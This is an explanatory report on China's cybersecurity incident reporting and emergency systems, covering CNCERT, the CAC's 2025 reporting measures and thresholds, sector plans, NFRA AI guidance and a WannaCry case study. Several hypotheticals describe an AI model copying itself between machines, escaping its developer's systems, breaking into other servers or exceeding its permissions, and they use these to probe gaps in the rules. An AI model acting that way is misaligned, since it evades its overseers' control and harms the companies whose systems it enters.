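Few of CNCERT's overall figures are recent. China Daily's *CNCERT network security incident disposal cooperation* (2022) put its caseload at more than 100,000 incidents a year, or about 270 a day. Most of these must be fairly routine, since no organisation could run a major investigation every five minutes. The total is evidence that CNCERT can process many ordinary cases, but not that it can handle a grave one well.

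In 2023 CNCERT produced 52 weekly reports in Chinese, which it emailed to more than 400 organisations and individuals and posted on its website. It also produced 52 reports in English, 52 on software vulnerabilities and eight articles for journals and magazines. Weekly reports are useful for following trends, but they are too slow to help stop an attack that spreads within hours. For such attacks, CNCERT contacts the organisations at risk directly and issues public notices.

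No comparable totals appear to be public for 2025 or 2026, but CNCERT's 2026 notices show that it is still investigating and publishing. The June notice included CNCERT's second list of harmful add-ons, and the October notice dealt with the gambling sites.

### Two vulnerability databases

A vulnerability is a flaw in a product that an attacker could exploit. CNCERT runs the China National Vulnerability Database (CNVD) and summarises it in the weekly vulnerability reports. MIIT runs a separate database with a confusingly similar name, NVDB. Both organisations also publish advice.

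The main difference is that manufacturers have a legal duty to report to MIIT's platform but not to CNVD. National rules on product vulnerabilities that took effect in September 2021 require companies that make network products to report flaws in them to the platform, which then passes the information to CNCERT. In principle, then, MIIT learns first about flaws that manufacturers find in their own products, while CNCERT can also learn of flaws from its partners, tests and incident work.

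The advice from CNCERT and NVDB can overlap. In March 2026 they published separate advice on OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, within a day of each other, according to headlines carried by 每日经济新闻's *国家互联网应急中心提醒：部分智能体技能包（Skills）存在越狱和挖矿风险* (2026). Two sets of advice may reach more people, and one team may catch something the other missed. But it is inconvenient for a company to have to read both during an emergency and decide what to do if they differ.

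Neither database suits every problem with an AI model. A flaw in the software that runs a model is easy to record because engineers can identify the affected version and issue a fix. A model's tendency to help with weapons is harder to record because it may appear only with certain prompts, and retraining may reduce it without removing it.

### What the sensors miss

CNCERT's system is built for the public internet and detects much less of what happens inside organisations. Under the 2009 rules, carriers must report security problems inside the systems of important customers, such as banks and power companies, but only the problems they have learned of. A carrier can see that a bank's connection has failed, but the bank may be the only one that knows an intruder has been reading its files for a month.

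The first step of the 2017 procedure leaves a similar gap. A company that finds a threat affecting only itself has to deal with it, but the threat rules do not require it to tell anyone. Separate rules on reporting incidents may still apply if there is enough damage. A company that contains a threat in time could easily keep it private, even though other companies might have learned from it.

A sensor outside a network can sometimes pick up signs of a problem inside it. A hijacked computer may contact a known control server, or a company's machines may suddenly send out huge amounts of traffic. These signs are much weaker if the attacker uses an address that is not yet on any list and keeps the traffic low. Encryption makes detection harder still, because an observer can usually see which machines are communicating and how much they send, but not what the messages contain.

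The same limits apply to AI companies. If someone asks a chatbot for help with a biological weapon, a network sensor would probably record only an ordinary encrypted connection to a popular website. If a model copies itself between machines within its developer's data centre, the traffic may never reach a carrier's network. CNCERT would have a better chance of noticing a model that broke into other companies' systems, but by then the model would already have escaped its developer's systems.

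CNCERT can fill some of these gaps by working with the companies that hold the information. Its June 2026 notice thanked Tencent, Baidu, Volcano Engine (ByteDance's cloud business) and the security companies NSFOCUS and Qi'anxin for technical support. The first three run AI services, so they can see activity that sensors on a carrier's network would miss, but they would also lose the most from a public warning about their own models.

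## How incidents must be reported, and how fast

CNCERT's sensors detect little of what happens inside an organisation, so officials rely on organisations to report their own incidents. Since 1 November 2025, the CAC's National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Management Measures (the 2025 measures) have set deadlines for these reports. The CAC published a draft for comment in December 2023 and adopted the final text on 11 September 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China adopted National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Management Measures*. An article on LexBlog called the measures China's first comprehensive incident-reporting rules for all sectors. The basic duty to report comes from earlier laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information, and the 2025 measures fill in the details, according to Mayer Brown's *China's Cybersecurity Incident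 Reporting Measures Come into Effect* (2025).

### Who reports, to whom and by when

The measures apply to every "network operator" in China, meaning anyone who owns or manages a network or provides services through one. Zhong Lun's *China's New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Rules* pointed out that the law defines a network so broadly that a wide range of businesses qualify. A company that offers an AI chatbot to the Chinese public is clearly included. Incidents involving state secrets follow separate rules.

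The definition of an incident is close to the one in the 2017 plan, but it also mentions harm to "business applications".

Operators have to report only incidents that are relatively serious or worse, and they are the first to grade them. The haulage company in the earlier example, with a few dozen locked computers, would probably fall below this threshold. Under the 2017 plan it should still report without waiting for a grade, but the new deadlines would not apply, even though its report would have been the earliest clue to a national emergency.

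The deadlines depend on the kind of operator. This table follows the CAC's published answers to journalists about the measures:

| Operator | First report goes to | Deadline | If the incident is serious or extremely serious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical information infrastructure | The regulator that protects infrastructure in that sector, and the police | 1 hour | The regulator tells the CAC and the Ministry of Public Security within 30 minutes |
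| Central Party and state bodies, and units directly under them | The body's own cyberspace office | 2 hours | That office tells the CAC within 1 hour |
| All other operators | The provincial cyberspace office | 4 hours | That office tells the CAC within 1 hour, and also informs other provincial departments |

If everyone uses the full time allowed, the CAC learns of a grave incident within an hour and a half when an infrastructure operator reports it, three hours when a central body does, and five hours when anyone else does. Most AI companies are presumably in the last group. Operators must also follow any reporting rules for their own sector and promptly tell the police if they suspect a crime.

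According to the CAC's explanation, the one-hour limit for operators covers only critical infrastructure, and the 30-minute limit applies to the regulator that passes the report on. Some accounts describe stricter rules, such as CADE's *China introduces strict one-hour deadline for reporting major cyber incidents*, which gives all network operators one hour for serious incidents and 30 minutes for the most critical.

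It is harder to say when the reporting period begins. Under the *National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Administrative Procedures* (translated by China Law Library), operators assess an incident against the grading guide once they become aware of it. Zhong Lun counts the four hours from detection. But a company may detect an intruder in the morning and learn only that evening that the intruder copied a million people's records, in which case a cautious company would count from the morning.

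### What the reports contain

A full first report covers:

- the organisation's name and basic facts about the affected system
- when and where the incident happened or came to light, its type and grade, the harm so far, and what the operator has done about it
- how the incident may develop and what further harm it could cause
- a preliminary view of the cause
- leads for investigators, such as possible attackers, their route in and the weaknesses they used
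- planned next steps and any request for help
- what the operator has done to preserve the scene

For a ransomware attack, the operator must also report the ransom demanded, the payment method and the date. If it cannot determine the cause, effects or likely course of the incident by the deadline, it can send the first two items and the rest later.

Published accounts differ on how soon after the first report operators must submit a follow-up. China Law Library's translation gives 24 hours, while Zhong Lun says only "in a timely manner". The official reporting form gives 72 hours, according to JETRO's *「サイバーセキュリティ法（2025年改正）」および「国家サイバーセキュリティインシデント報告管理弁法」の要点整理と対応策* (2026), a guide that Japan's trade promotion agency commissioned from a Beijing law firm. The form is probably the best guide to current practice. Whichever deadline applies, operators must report important new developments immediately.

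The operator sends a final report through the same channel within 30 days after it finishes handling the incident. The report covers the cause, the response, the damage, who was responsible, and what the operator has fixed and learned.

Operators must also require their security and maintenance suppliers, by contract or other means, to tell them promptly about incidents. A supplier often sees the first signs of an incident, and if it caused the problem, it has a motive to fix it without telling the operator.

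### CNCERT's part

CNCERT provides much of the infrastructure for receiving reports. The cyberspace authorities have opened six channels under the name 12387: a telephone hotline, a website, a WeChat mini-program, CNCERT's own WeChat account, an email address and a fax number. The website and email address use CNCERT's internet domain. Members of the public can also use these channels, and the measures encourage them to report the more serious incidents.

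By law, reports must still go to the authorities in the table. An infrastructure operator has to report to its sector regulator and the police within an hour, so contacting CNCERT alone would not be enough.

### The thresholds

The CAC attached the final version of its 2023 grading guide to the measures. Its numerical tests are based on a national standard, and an incident normally has to meet only one test to receive a grade. The figures below come mainly from the full translation in Morgan Lewis' *China Issues New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Framework* (2025).

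| Test | Extremely serious | Serious | Relatively serious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical information infrastructure stops | 6 hours entirely, or 24 hours for main functions | 1 hour entirely, or 3 hours for main functions | 10 minutes entirely, or 30 minutes for main functions (sources differ) |
| Disruption to work and daily life, including utilities, transport, medical care and shopping | 50% of a province's people, or 10 million people | 50% of a city's people, or probably 1 million people | 30% of a city's people, or 100,000 people |
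| Leaked personal information | 100 million people | 10 million people | 1 million people |
| Direct economic loss | 100 million yuan | 20 million yuan | 5 million yuan |
| Official and major news websites unreachable | 24 hours | 6 hours | 2 hours |
| Hacked sites spread illegal content | 6 hours on a home page, 100,000 shares or 1 million views | 2 hours on a home page, 10,000 shares or 100,000 views | 30 minutes on a home page, 1,000 shares or 10,000 views |

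The two website tests cover more sites at the lower grades. An outage is extremely serious only if it affects provincial or higher government portals or the main central news sites, while the lower grades also cover city-level bodies. The guide has two other tests without numerical thresholds. One covers the theft, leak or alteration of "important data" or "core data", legal categories for data that matter to national security, the economy or the public. The other is the catch-all from the 2017 plan.

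Two of the figures are uncertain. In the "serious" column, Morgan Lewis gives 10 million as the number of people whose daily life is affected, but that many would already make the incident extremely serious. The 2023 draft guide had 1 million, so 10 million is probably a mistake. For the shortest infrastructure outages, JETRO gives 30 minutes and two hours, the same as the draft. Morgan Lewis' lower figures seem more likely, because the CAC also shortened the outage times for a serious incident, from two and six hours in the draft to one and three.

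The final guide is stricter than the draft about short infrastructure failures, but the CAC raised the share of the population that a regional disruption has to affect, from 30% to 50% of a province for the top grade and from 10% to 30% of a city for the lowest reportable grade. It also added medical care and shopping to the list of disrupted services. The limits for personal information and economic loss did not change, and neither did the top limits for infrastructure.

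### Penalties and leniency

The 2025 measures set no fines of their own and leave punishment to other laws. If a late, missing, false or concealed report leads to grave harm, the authorities must punish the operator and the people responsible more heavily. Government agencies and their staff can also face sanctions for breaking the reporting rules.

The most relevant fines are in the Cybersecurity Law, whose amended version took effect on 1 January 2026. Under the old version, an ordinary operator that neglected its security duties first received a warning and an order to correct the problem. It was fined 10,000 to 100,000 yuan only if it refused or if harm followed, according to a draft penalty guide from Beijing's police. The authorities can now fine an operator for the violation itself. JETRO's guide lists incident reporting among the duties covered, and puts the maximum fine for the most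 serious consequences at 10 million yuan for a company and 1 million for an individual. Fang Yu, a commentator on the amendment, puts the old maximum for operators of critical infrastructure at 1 million yuan.

A company that loses personal information could face much larger fines. Zhong Lun warned that breaking the reporting measures may also violate the Personal Information Protection Law, which allows fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of annual turnover.

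An operator can receive a lighter penalty, or none, if it took reasonable precautions, followed its emergency plan, effectively reduced the harm and reported on time. It must meet all four conditions, so a company with poor security cannot count on leniency just because it reported within the hour. Such a company may still qualify for leniency under Article 73 of the amended Cybersecurity Law, which applies the general rules on lighter administrative penalties. Those rules favour offenders who disclose a violation the authorities did not know about, or who undo the damage on their own initiative.

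In a state television report on the amendment carried by Huanqiu (2026), the legal scholar Zhi Zhenfeng argued that personal liability would make security staff more conscientious. It could also make them hesitate to report an incident, since the person who grades it may be the one who failed to prevent it. Counting 900,000 victims instead of 1.1 million might remove the duty to report. The heavier penalties for concealment discourage undercounting, but only if someone later finds out the true number.

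### A worked example: a chatbot provider

Suppose a private chatbot company discovers at 9 a.m. on a Monday that an intruder has copied the phone numbers and chat histories of 12 million people in China. It immediately takes its service offline for ten hours. About 3 million people use the chatbot on a normal day, and the direct loss is 8 million yuan. The authorities have not designated the company as critical information infrastructure.

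The incident is graded serious because the leak affects 12 million people, which is above the threshold of 10 million for that grade and far below the 100 million for an extremely serious incident. The financial loss alone would make the incident only relatively serious.

The outage is harder to grade because the guide sets no general limit on how long a private online service can be down. If officials regard the chatbot as part of people's work and daily life, the outage would count as serious, because it affected 3 million users and the threshold is probably 1 million. The six-hour website test would give the same result, but it refers to organisations "at or above the municipal level", which fits a state-owned enterprise better than a private start-up, and Zhong Lun leaves it out of its list for ordinary companies. The incident is serious on any of these readings and calls for a level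 II response. It would be graded higher only if the chat histories contained something worse, such as important data whose theft poses an extremely serious threat.

The company has until 1 p.m. to report to its provincial cyberspace office, which must tell the CAC within an hour of receiving the report and inform other provincial departments. The company must also promptly tell the police, since copying the data was presumably a crime. The data laws also require it to notify its users, although the Personal Information Protection Law makes an exception if the company has effectively prevented harm to them.

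At 1 p.m. the service is still down and nobody knows the final loss, so whether the company must file a first report depends mostly on the leak. If engineers have confirmed only 600,000 victims by then, the leak is still below the reporting threshold. The company then has to decide whether a chatbot outage counts as a disruption to daily life, which must be reported if it affects 100,000 people. If it reports at 1 p.m., it has until 1 p.m. on Thursday to add the missing details, according to the official form. If it finishes handling the incident on 10 June, the final report is due by 10 July.

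If the chatbot were critical information infrastructure, however, the company would have to tell its sector regulator and the police by 10 a.m. The incident would become extremely serious at 3 p.m., after six hours of total interruption, even if the intruder had copied nothing.

Now suppose that the same company's safety testers find that an unreleased model can guide a beginner through making a dangerous virus. They ran the test on an isolated machine, and the model damaged nothing. The finding meets none of the numerical thresholds, because no system has stopped, no data have leaked, no hacked site has spread illegal content and the company has lost no money. The catch-all does not apply either, because it covers only cybersecurity incidents, and nothing has harmed a network, system, data or application. The 2025 measures therefore do not require the company to tell anyone. Nor does the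 amended Cybersecurity Law, because its new article on AI creates no binding obligations for developers, as AI Safety in China noted.

The company could still choose to report. The 12387 form, which JETRO reproduces, has a box for a "latent security risk" and lets the sender choose "other" as the grade. An official who received such a report would have no grade to give it and no deadline for passing it on. If the model later got out of the test machine and broke into another company's servers, its developer would have four hours to report the break-in, provided the damage was at least relatively serious.

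## Emergency systems in telecoms, industry, finance and critical infrastructure

The CAC's reporting rules apply across the economy, but telecoms, industrial and financial regulators also have their own emergency rules. These use the national plan's four grades, often with different thresholds and shorter deadlines. A company can be subject to several sets of rules, and an AI company probably would be.

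### The public internet

MIIT published its emergency plan for the public internet on 14 November 2017, and China Justice Observer's *Contingency Plans on Public Internet Safety Emergency* lists it as still valid. According to USITO's *MIIT Issues Cybersecurity Emergency Response Plan for Public Internet*, the plan covers basic telecoms carriers, organisations that manage or sell domain names, and internet companies, including those that run platforms for industry. It applies when an attack, intrusion, malicious program or similar event causes an outage, leak or infection serious enough to need a response from the telecoms regulators.

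CMS gives examples for each grade:

- **Extremely serious.** Users across the country cannot get online, the .cn domain name system slows sharply, more than 100 million users' information leaks, or a virus spreads widely nationwide.
- **Serious.** Users in several provinces cannot get online, major websites or large domain name systems fail nationwide, more than 10 million users' information leaks, or viruses break out in several provinces.
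- **Relatively serious.** The loss of access, website failures or virus outbreak affects a single province, or more than 1 million users' information leaks.
- **General.** Users in one city cannot get online, or more than 100,000 users' information leaks.

The .cn system translates web addresses ending in .cn into the numerical addresses that computers use. If it fails, millions of Chinese websites become hard to reach, even if their own servers are working.

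These examples are mostly defined by how many people lose access or data, and over how wide an area. An AI agent that spread malicious code across the country would easily fit the top grade, but a chatbot that helped someone make a weapon would not. The grade's catch-all, like the national plan's, covers only cybersecurity incidents.

Companies must immediately report an incident to the local telecoms regulator and to an emergency office under the CAC and MIIT, including when it happened, its likely reach, the risks and what they have done so far. This duty covers smaller leaks than the CAC's. A leak of 200,000 people's information is a general incident under MIIT's plan, while the CAC's numerical threshold for reporting a leak is 1 million people.

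The emergency office or the local regulator then sets a response level and instructs the companies. It can tell them to add bandwidth, filter attack traffic, fix flaws, switch to backup data, close ports (the numbered channels that programs use to communicate) or temporarily shut down the systems involved. After a large leak, the company must also tell its users and advise them on how to avoid further harm, such as fraud.

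Warnings use the national colour scale. Under the 2017 plan, only the national emergency office can issue a red warning, so MIIT has to go through the CAC for one, even when the threat concerns only the networks MIIT regulates.

### Factories and industrial data

The industrial internet connects factory machines, the computers that control them and the software that manages production, so an intruder can stop a production line or damage equipment.

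MIIT's *工业控制系统信息安全事件应急管理工作指南* (2017), a guide to emergencies in industrial control systems, covers events that affect normal production and cause, or may cause, serious harm to those systems or their data. MIIT and its local counterparts mostly give guidance. Specialist technical bodies monitor risks, issue threat warnings and help with incidents, while each industrial company is responsible for its own systems. Local regulators, technical bodies and companies name liaison officers and register them with MIIT.

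MIIT's *工业和信息化领域数据安全事件应急预案（试行）* (2024), a newer trial plan for data incidents in industry, telecoms and radio, has much more detail on reporting and command. It took effect on 1 November 2024 and applies when someone alters, destroys, leaks, or illegally obtains or uses data and this harms national security, the public interest, or the rights of people or organisations. Unlike the 2017 national plan, it does not require wider harm to society.

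Suppose hackers steal design files from a carmaker. The company itself grades how serious the theft is, and must immediately tell the local regulator if it is "relatively serious" or worse. If the regulator thinks the theft is "serious" or "extremely serious", it has 10 minutes to telephone MIIT's data security office and 30 minutes to report in writing. That office then has 20 minutes to telephone the ministry's leading group for cybersecurity and 40 minutes to write to it. If each body's deadline starts when it learns of the theft, the leading group could hear within 30 minutes of the local regulator finding out.

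Command of the response depends on the incident's grade. The ministry's data security office coordinates the response at levels I and II, and at level I it works under the leading group. Local regulators handle level III, and the company handles level IV itself. Local regulators can issue yellow and blue warnings, while red and orange ones need the leading group's consent. The duties during red and orange warnings resemble those in the national plan.

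The plan's financial thresholds are very different from the CAC's:

| Grade | Direct loss under the CAC's guide | Direct loss under MIIT's data plan |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely serious | 100 million yuan | 1 billion yuan |
| Serious | 20 million yuan | 100 million yuan |
| Relatively serious | 5 million yuan | 50 million yuan |

If the theft costs the carmaker 30 million yuan and meets no other test, the CAC would class it as a serious incident and MIIT as a general one. The carmaker must report it to the provincial cyberspace office within four hours, but MIIT's data plan does not require it to tell the industry regulator. The national plan calls for a level II response led by a province or ministry, while MIIT's plan leaves the company to deal with the theft. Officials would presumably follow the national grade, but they could lose time working out why the two differ.

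MIIT is also responsible for building systems that detect leaks, tampering, unauthorised access, improper transfers and unusual traffic. Local regulators build their own, and companies must cooperate. These systems might detect someone copying an AI model's parameters out of a data centre, because the files are large. However, the data plan does not mention AI, and the theft of a dangerous model could cause harm far beyond the model's financial value.

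### Banks and insurers

Finance has two main incident regulators. The People's Bank of China, the central bank, has had its own reporting rules since 1 August 2025. They cover its areas of business, including payments, credit reporting, the interbank market and cross-border renminbi transactions, according to MLex's *China starts new cybersecurity reporting measures for financial institutions* (2025). The National Financial Regulatory Administration (NFRA) supervises banks and insurers more generally.

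The law firm Han Kun compared their rules in *筑安于数* (2026). A financial institution must send the central bank a short report within one hour if an incident is relatively serious or worse, and a full written report within 24 hours. For the top two grades, it must also send updates at least every two hours. A final report is due within 10 working days after the institution finishes handling the incident, though it can send a preliminary version first and normally take up to 40 working days for the final one.

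The central bank's thresholds for leaks are low. An incident is relatively serious if it exposes 500 credit or property records, or 50,000 items of personal information. The low limit for credit records makes sense because a criminal can do more damage with a few hundred credit files than with thousands of email addresses. The low thresholds also mean that the central bank will hear about many leaks that fall below the CAC's thresholds.

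The NFRA's existing data rules require a first report within two hours, whatever the incident's grade. In July 2026 it published draft cybersecurity rules for banks and insurers that set the same limit for incidents graded relatively serious or above. An outage would count as extremely serious if it stopped business in at least two provinces for three hours, or in one province for six. The institution would then have to notify users and update regulators every two hours until it solved the problem, according to Caixin's *China Proposes Strict Cybersecurity Rules for Banks, Insurers* (2026). Top executives would be accountable for severe outages and breaches.

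### Critical infrastructure

State Council regulations from 2021 add further emergency arrangements for critical information infrastructure. In each sector, a designated department runs monitoring, warnings and drills, and decides which systems count as critical. Not every system in an important sector qualifies. A bank's national payment system might qualify, for example, but not its recruitment website.

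Under the police ministry's 2020 guidance, as translated by DigiChina, each sector department writes its own criteria for designation and files them with the ministry. The department then tells the operators and the ministry which systems it has chosen. The guidance names cloud platforms, big data platforms and industrial control systems among the candidates. If a system changes significantly, the operator must tell the department so that it can reconsider the designation.

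Four financial regulators proposed a version for their own sector in July 2026. Under that draft, which Han Kun analysed in *统一底线与协同监管* (2026), the regulators would notify the police of each designation and send a copy to the cyberspace authorities. An operator would need a chief cybersecurity officer, a named security manager for each facility and background checks on key staff. It would also have to test its security and assess its risks at least once a year. The comment period ended on 3 August, and no final version appears to have come out.

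Designation also brings an operator under the CAC's one-hour reporting deadline and its thresholds for infrastructure outages.

### The four systems compared

The table gives the main rules for each sector. The industry column follows MIIT's data plan, and the top-grade triggers are only examples.

| | Public internet | Industry | Finance | Critical infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who leads | Emergency office under the CAC and MIIT, with local telecoms regulators | MIIT for the top two grades, local regulators for the third | Central bank or NFRA, depending on the business | Designated department in each sector, with the police supervising |
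| Who monitors | Carriers, internet companies and CNCERT | Companies, regulators and their technical bodies | Financial institutions and their regulators | Operators and the sector department |
| What triggers the top grade | Nationwide loss of access or a sharp slowdown of the .cn system | Widespread factory stoppages or a loss of 1 billion yuan | For the central bank, 10 million people affected | Total stoppage for 6 hours, or main functions for 24 |
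| First report | Immediately | Immediately, if relatively serious or worse | 1 hour to the central bank, 2 hours to the NFRA | 1 hour to the sector department and police |
| Who can order a shutdown | Emergency office or local telecoms regulator | The company, with regulators directing the response | The institution, under its own emergency plan | The operator, or the national headquarters at level I |

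The telecoms plan gives the clearest power to shut systems down. In the other sectors, the organisation that runs the system usually has to act first, partly because outsiders may not know what else will fail when they switch it off. For example, a regulator who stops a chemical plant's control system without consulting its engineers could cause an accident.

### Where the systems join and compete

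The sector systems connect to the national one mainly at the top. MIIT's emergency office for the public internet works under both MIIT and the CAC, and the national headquarters can take command of any extremely serious cyber incident. Data incidents also have a separate route, in which MIIT sends serious ones to the office of the national data security coordination mechanism, which can decide to start a level I response. But under the February 2025 general plan, the CAC coordinates data incidents too, so two national bodies could have a claim to coordinate the response to a large data theft by hackers.

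Some of this overlap arises because the reporting duties come from three laws, which Conventus Law's *New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures In China* matches to three kinds of incident: cyber, data and personal information. A single break-in can easily be all three. Under the central bank's draft rules of January 2025, institutions would still have to report to the central bank and other authorities such as the CAC, and also to the police if a crime was involved, according to Hunton's *China Issued Draft Administrative Measures for Reporting of Cybersecurity Incidents*.

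In a hypothetical attack, an intruder disables part of a cloud provider's data centre for four hours. A bank's payment system that runs there stops completely in two provinces, affecting 2 million people. The payment system is critical infrastructure, but the authorities have not designated the cloud platform as such.

The grade depends on who is looking:

- Under the CAC's guide, the incident is serious because critical infrastructure stopped for more than one hour but less than six.
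- Under the central bank's rules, it is also serious because it affected more than 1 million people but fewer than 10 million.
- Under the NFRA's draft, it would be extremely serious because business stopped in two provinces for more than three hours.
- Under MIIT's public internet plan, the grade is unclear. People in both provinces can still get online, and the bank's website may not count as a major one.

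The bank must report within an hour to the department responsible for its infrastructure, the police and the central bank. Under the draft, it would also have to tell the NFRA within two hours. The cloud provider must report to the telecoms regulator immediately and to the provincial cyberspace office within four hours. It should also tell the police, since the intrusion was presumably a crime.

The CAC may therefore hear about the bank from a financial regulator and about the cloud provider from a provincial office. If nobody connects the reports, officials could treat one attack as two. Having several channels can also help, because the bank may not know why its servers failed and the cloud provider may not know that a payment system was running on them. But this works only if someone combines the reports quickly.

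Regulators have noticed the problem, and the joint financial draft has a chapter on coordination. The draft would require local branches of the financial regulators to share information about incidents and threats. Han Kun still warned that one incident could involve financial, cyber, data, personal information and encryption regulators at once. It advised institutions to agree on one internal system for grading incidents and passing on reports. This would help a bank's staff, but they would still have to convert their grade to fit each regulator's grading system.

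Even a small organisation has to deal with both the cyberspace authorities and the police. Chongqing's local financial regulator (重庆市地方金融监督管理局) has a plan for its own computer systems that copies the national grades, colours and response levels. The head of its general office leads the emergency team, which notifies both the city's cyberspace office and the police's network security unit in a serious incident. The plan has no step for deciding which takes charge if their instructions conflict.

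### Which rules apply to AI companies

None of the sector plans described here has a separate category for AI developers. A company that offers a public chatbot is probably an internet company under MIIT's 2017 plan, so it would report a cyberattack to both the telecoms regulator and the provincial cyberspace office. If it stores telecoms or industrial data, MIIT's data plan may also apply.

A cloud provider is in a similar position, but it is more likely to be designated critical infrastructure because the police ministry specifically mentioned cloud platforms. This could matter if an AI model escaped control and ran on rented servers. If the model made the provider's platform fail, the provider might have an hour to report it, while an undesignated developer would have four hours to report an incident on its own systems. Neither deadline would apply if the model ran on a properly rented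 server without damaging anything.

Among these sectors, only finance has guidance that names AI directly. On 18 June 2026 the NFRA issued *关于银行业保险业人工智能安全开发应用的指导意见*, its guidance on the safe development and use of AI in banking and insurance. It treats AI used for transactions, loan approvals, insurance claims and several other sensitive tasks as high-risk. An institution's risk committee must approve each high-risk use. Staff must be able to supervise and intervene at critical points. The institution must also set conditions for stopping the model in an emergency and have a backup system or a way for people to take over the work.

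If a bank's loan model suddenly started approving almost everyone, this would not fit the usual definition of a cyber incident, because the model could still be online and untouched by any intruder. Under the guidance, the bank should notice the change, stop the model if the agreed conditions are met and return decisions to its staff. This is much closer to a response to dangerous AI behaviour than anything in the telecoms or industrial plans.

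The guidance also tells institutions to guard against AI agents that leak data, exceed their permissions, misuse tools or run out of control. Institutions must report to the NFRA when they use generative AI for public services or high-risk tasks, and the NFRA is to build a system for monitoring, warning and handling risks. But the guidance has no incident grades or warning colours for AI, and no deadline for reporting a model that behaves dangerously.

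The guidance's main principle is that whoever uses AI is responsible for it. This works well when a problem is limited to one bank. If 40 banks buy the same faulty model, each can stop using it, but none can make the developer withdraw it from everyone else. The guidance warns institutions about depending too heavily on one supplier and requires any outside generative model they use to have been through the cyberspace authorities' filing process, so the CAC would have a record of the developer. The NFRA could order the banks to act, but it would probably need the CAC or MIIT to deal with the developer. The guidance only asks departments to cooperate and share information.

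## WannaCry in May 2017 as a test of the system

WannaCry reached China on 12 May 2017, four months after governments received the 2017 plan and about six weeks before the public saw it. The outbreak is better documented than most Chinese cyber incidents because officials, security companies and reporters all published figures as it unfolded.

### How the worm spread

WannaCry was ransomware. It encrypted a victim's documents, and the attackers demanded about $300 in bitcoin to unlock them. It spread as a worm, copying itself between computers without anyone having to open an attachment. An infected computer searched for Windows machines with an open port 445, which Windows uses to share files. It then sent them a message that made any unpatched machine run the attackers' code, as the Chinese security company DBAPPSecurity explained in an emergency notice (2017).

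Before attacking, the worm tried to contact a long, meaningless web address and stopped if it got a reply. This "kill switch" had no effect until a British researcher registered the address soon after the outbreak began, which stopped many copies of the worm by accident, according to TechNode (2017).

Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw on 14 March. On 14 April, as CircleID reported, a group called the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue, an attack tool that exploited the flaw. The US National Security Agency had developed the tool. Windows users had 59 days to install the patch before the outbreak, and for the last 28 of them any criminal could download the tool.

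### The outbreak day by day

All times are Beijing time.

- 12 May, afternoon: Researchers at Cisco, an American network company, saw the first request for the kill-switch address at 15:24. Scanning for vulnerable machines rose sharply from just before 17:00, according to Cisco's slides for Chinese customers (2017).
- 12 May, evening: Mass infections began at about 20:00, according to slides by the Chinese security company Antiy. Qihoo 360, a large antivirus company, issued an emergency notice that day, *关于防范基于SMB文件共享传播的蠕虫病毒攻击紧急安全预警通告* (2017). China National Petroleum Corporation (CNPC) began cutting its petrol stations off from the network.
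- 13 May: CNCERT published an announcement and brought in Antiy and Qihoo 360 to analyse the worm and build defences, according to Zhao (2018), in *Cyber Attacks and Countermeasures*, a CNCERT presentation. By midday CNCERT had detected more than a million attacks and nearly 10,000 infected machines. In the evening the kill switch began to slow the spread, in an account carried by Huanqiu.
- 14 May: By 10:30 CNCERT's count had risen to about 35,000 infections. At 15:00 it released a manual on dealing with the worm. The CAC, CNCERT and the Ministry of Public Security also recommended Antiy's tools, according to Antiy's *Emergency Response Service*. Securities and banking regulators were telling institutions to inspect their own systems.
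- 15 May: Offices reopened after the weekend. The CAC announced that the worm had affected some companies and government departments but was spreading much more slowly.
- 17 May: CNCERT reported that attacks had fallen by more than half since the weekend, although an engineer there warned that the risk was still high.

Telecoms operators had done their most useful work before the outbreak. According to DBAPPSecurity, they blocked port 445 for home users after earlier worms had used it. During the outbreak, some mobile networks sent safety advice by text message. In Guangdong, the advice came from the provincial telecoms regulator.

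### Who suffered

Universities were prominent among the victims. The worm paralysed the internal network and student-card payments at Southwest University, according to Caixin Global's *‘WannaCry’ Ransomware Hijacks China’s Schools, Government Agencies* (2017). Students elsewhere lost access to theses and research data. Many campus computers had their own public internet addresses and no firewall or shared router between them and the internet, so the worm could reach port 445 directly.

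WannaCry also got into police networks. Global Voices' *Why is China Home to Half of the Computers Infected With WannaCry* (2017) reports that police in Xiangshui, Jiangsu province, closed the service that handles passports and travel permits, and that internet users described similar trouble in Shanghai and Beijing. Other government offices suspended services as a precaution. Zhuhai's housing fund, for example, temporarily closed its website to strengthen its security. A list of closed offices therefore overstates how many had infected computers.

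CNPC took more than 20,000 petrol stations offline, according to Soo, Ng and Chen in *Tens of thousands of Chinese firms, institutes affected in WannaCry global cyberattack*. The worm had reached some payment terminals, since a photograph of one shows the ransom demand, but much of the disruption came from the company's attempt to contain the worm. Drivers had to pay in cash, and about a fifth of the stations were still affected at noon on Sunday.

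### How many infections

CNCERT's early figures come from an interview with Yan Hanbing of its operations department in *让互联网装上“安全网”* (2017), by the state broadcaster CCTV. Qihoo 360's first count appears in NetEase's *Over 28,000 Organizations In China Have Been Attacked By WannaCrypt*. CNCERT's last count in the table comes from *China pays for Windows XP addiction as ‘WannaCry’ hits* (Keizer, 2017). The figure for universities comes from the China Education and Research Network, a campus network under the education ministry. Stephen Chen reported that figure in the South China Morning Post.

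| When | Who counted | What they counted | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 May, midday | CNCERT | Attacks | Over 1 million |
| 13 May, midday | CNCERT | Infected machines | Nearly 10,000 |
| 13 May, 19:00 | Qihoo 360 | Organisations attacked | 28,388 |
| 13 May, 20:00 | Qihoo 360 | Organisations infected | 29,372, including 4,341 in education |
| 14 May, 10:30 | CNCERT | Internet addresses attacked | About 2.42 million |
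| 14 May, 10:30 | CNCERT | Infected internet addresses | Nearly 35,000, about 18,000 of them in China |
| 15 May | CNCERT | Infected internet addresses in China | Over 23,000 |
| 15 May | Education network | Universities affected | 66 out of 1,600 |

Yan spoke of about 35,000 infected machines on 14 May. Xinhua's report from that morning, which Global Voices quoted, gives nearly the same number, but it counts internet addresses and places only about half of them, roughly 18,000, in China. The 35,000 should therefore be read as a count of addresses inside and outside China. A whole office can share one public address, so the 18,000 Chinese addresses could represent many more computers. Xinhua also reported, citing Qihoo 360, that the worm had infected hundreds of thousands of machines in China.

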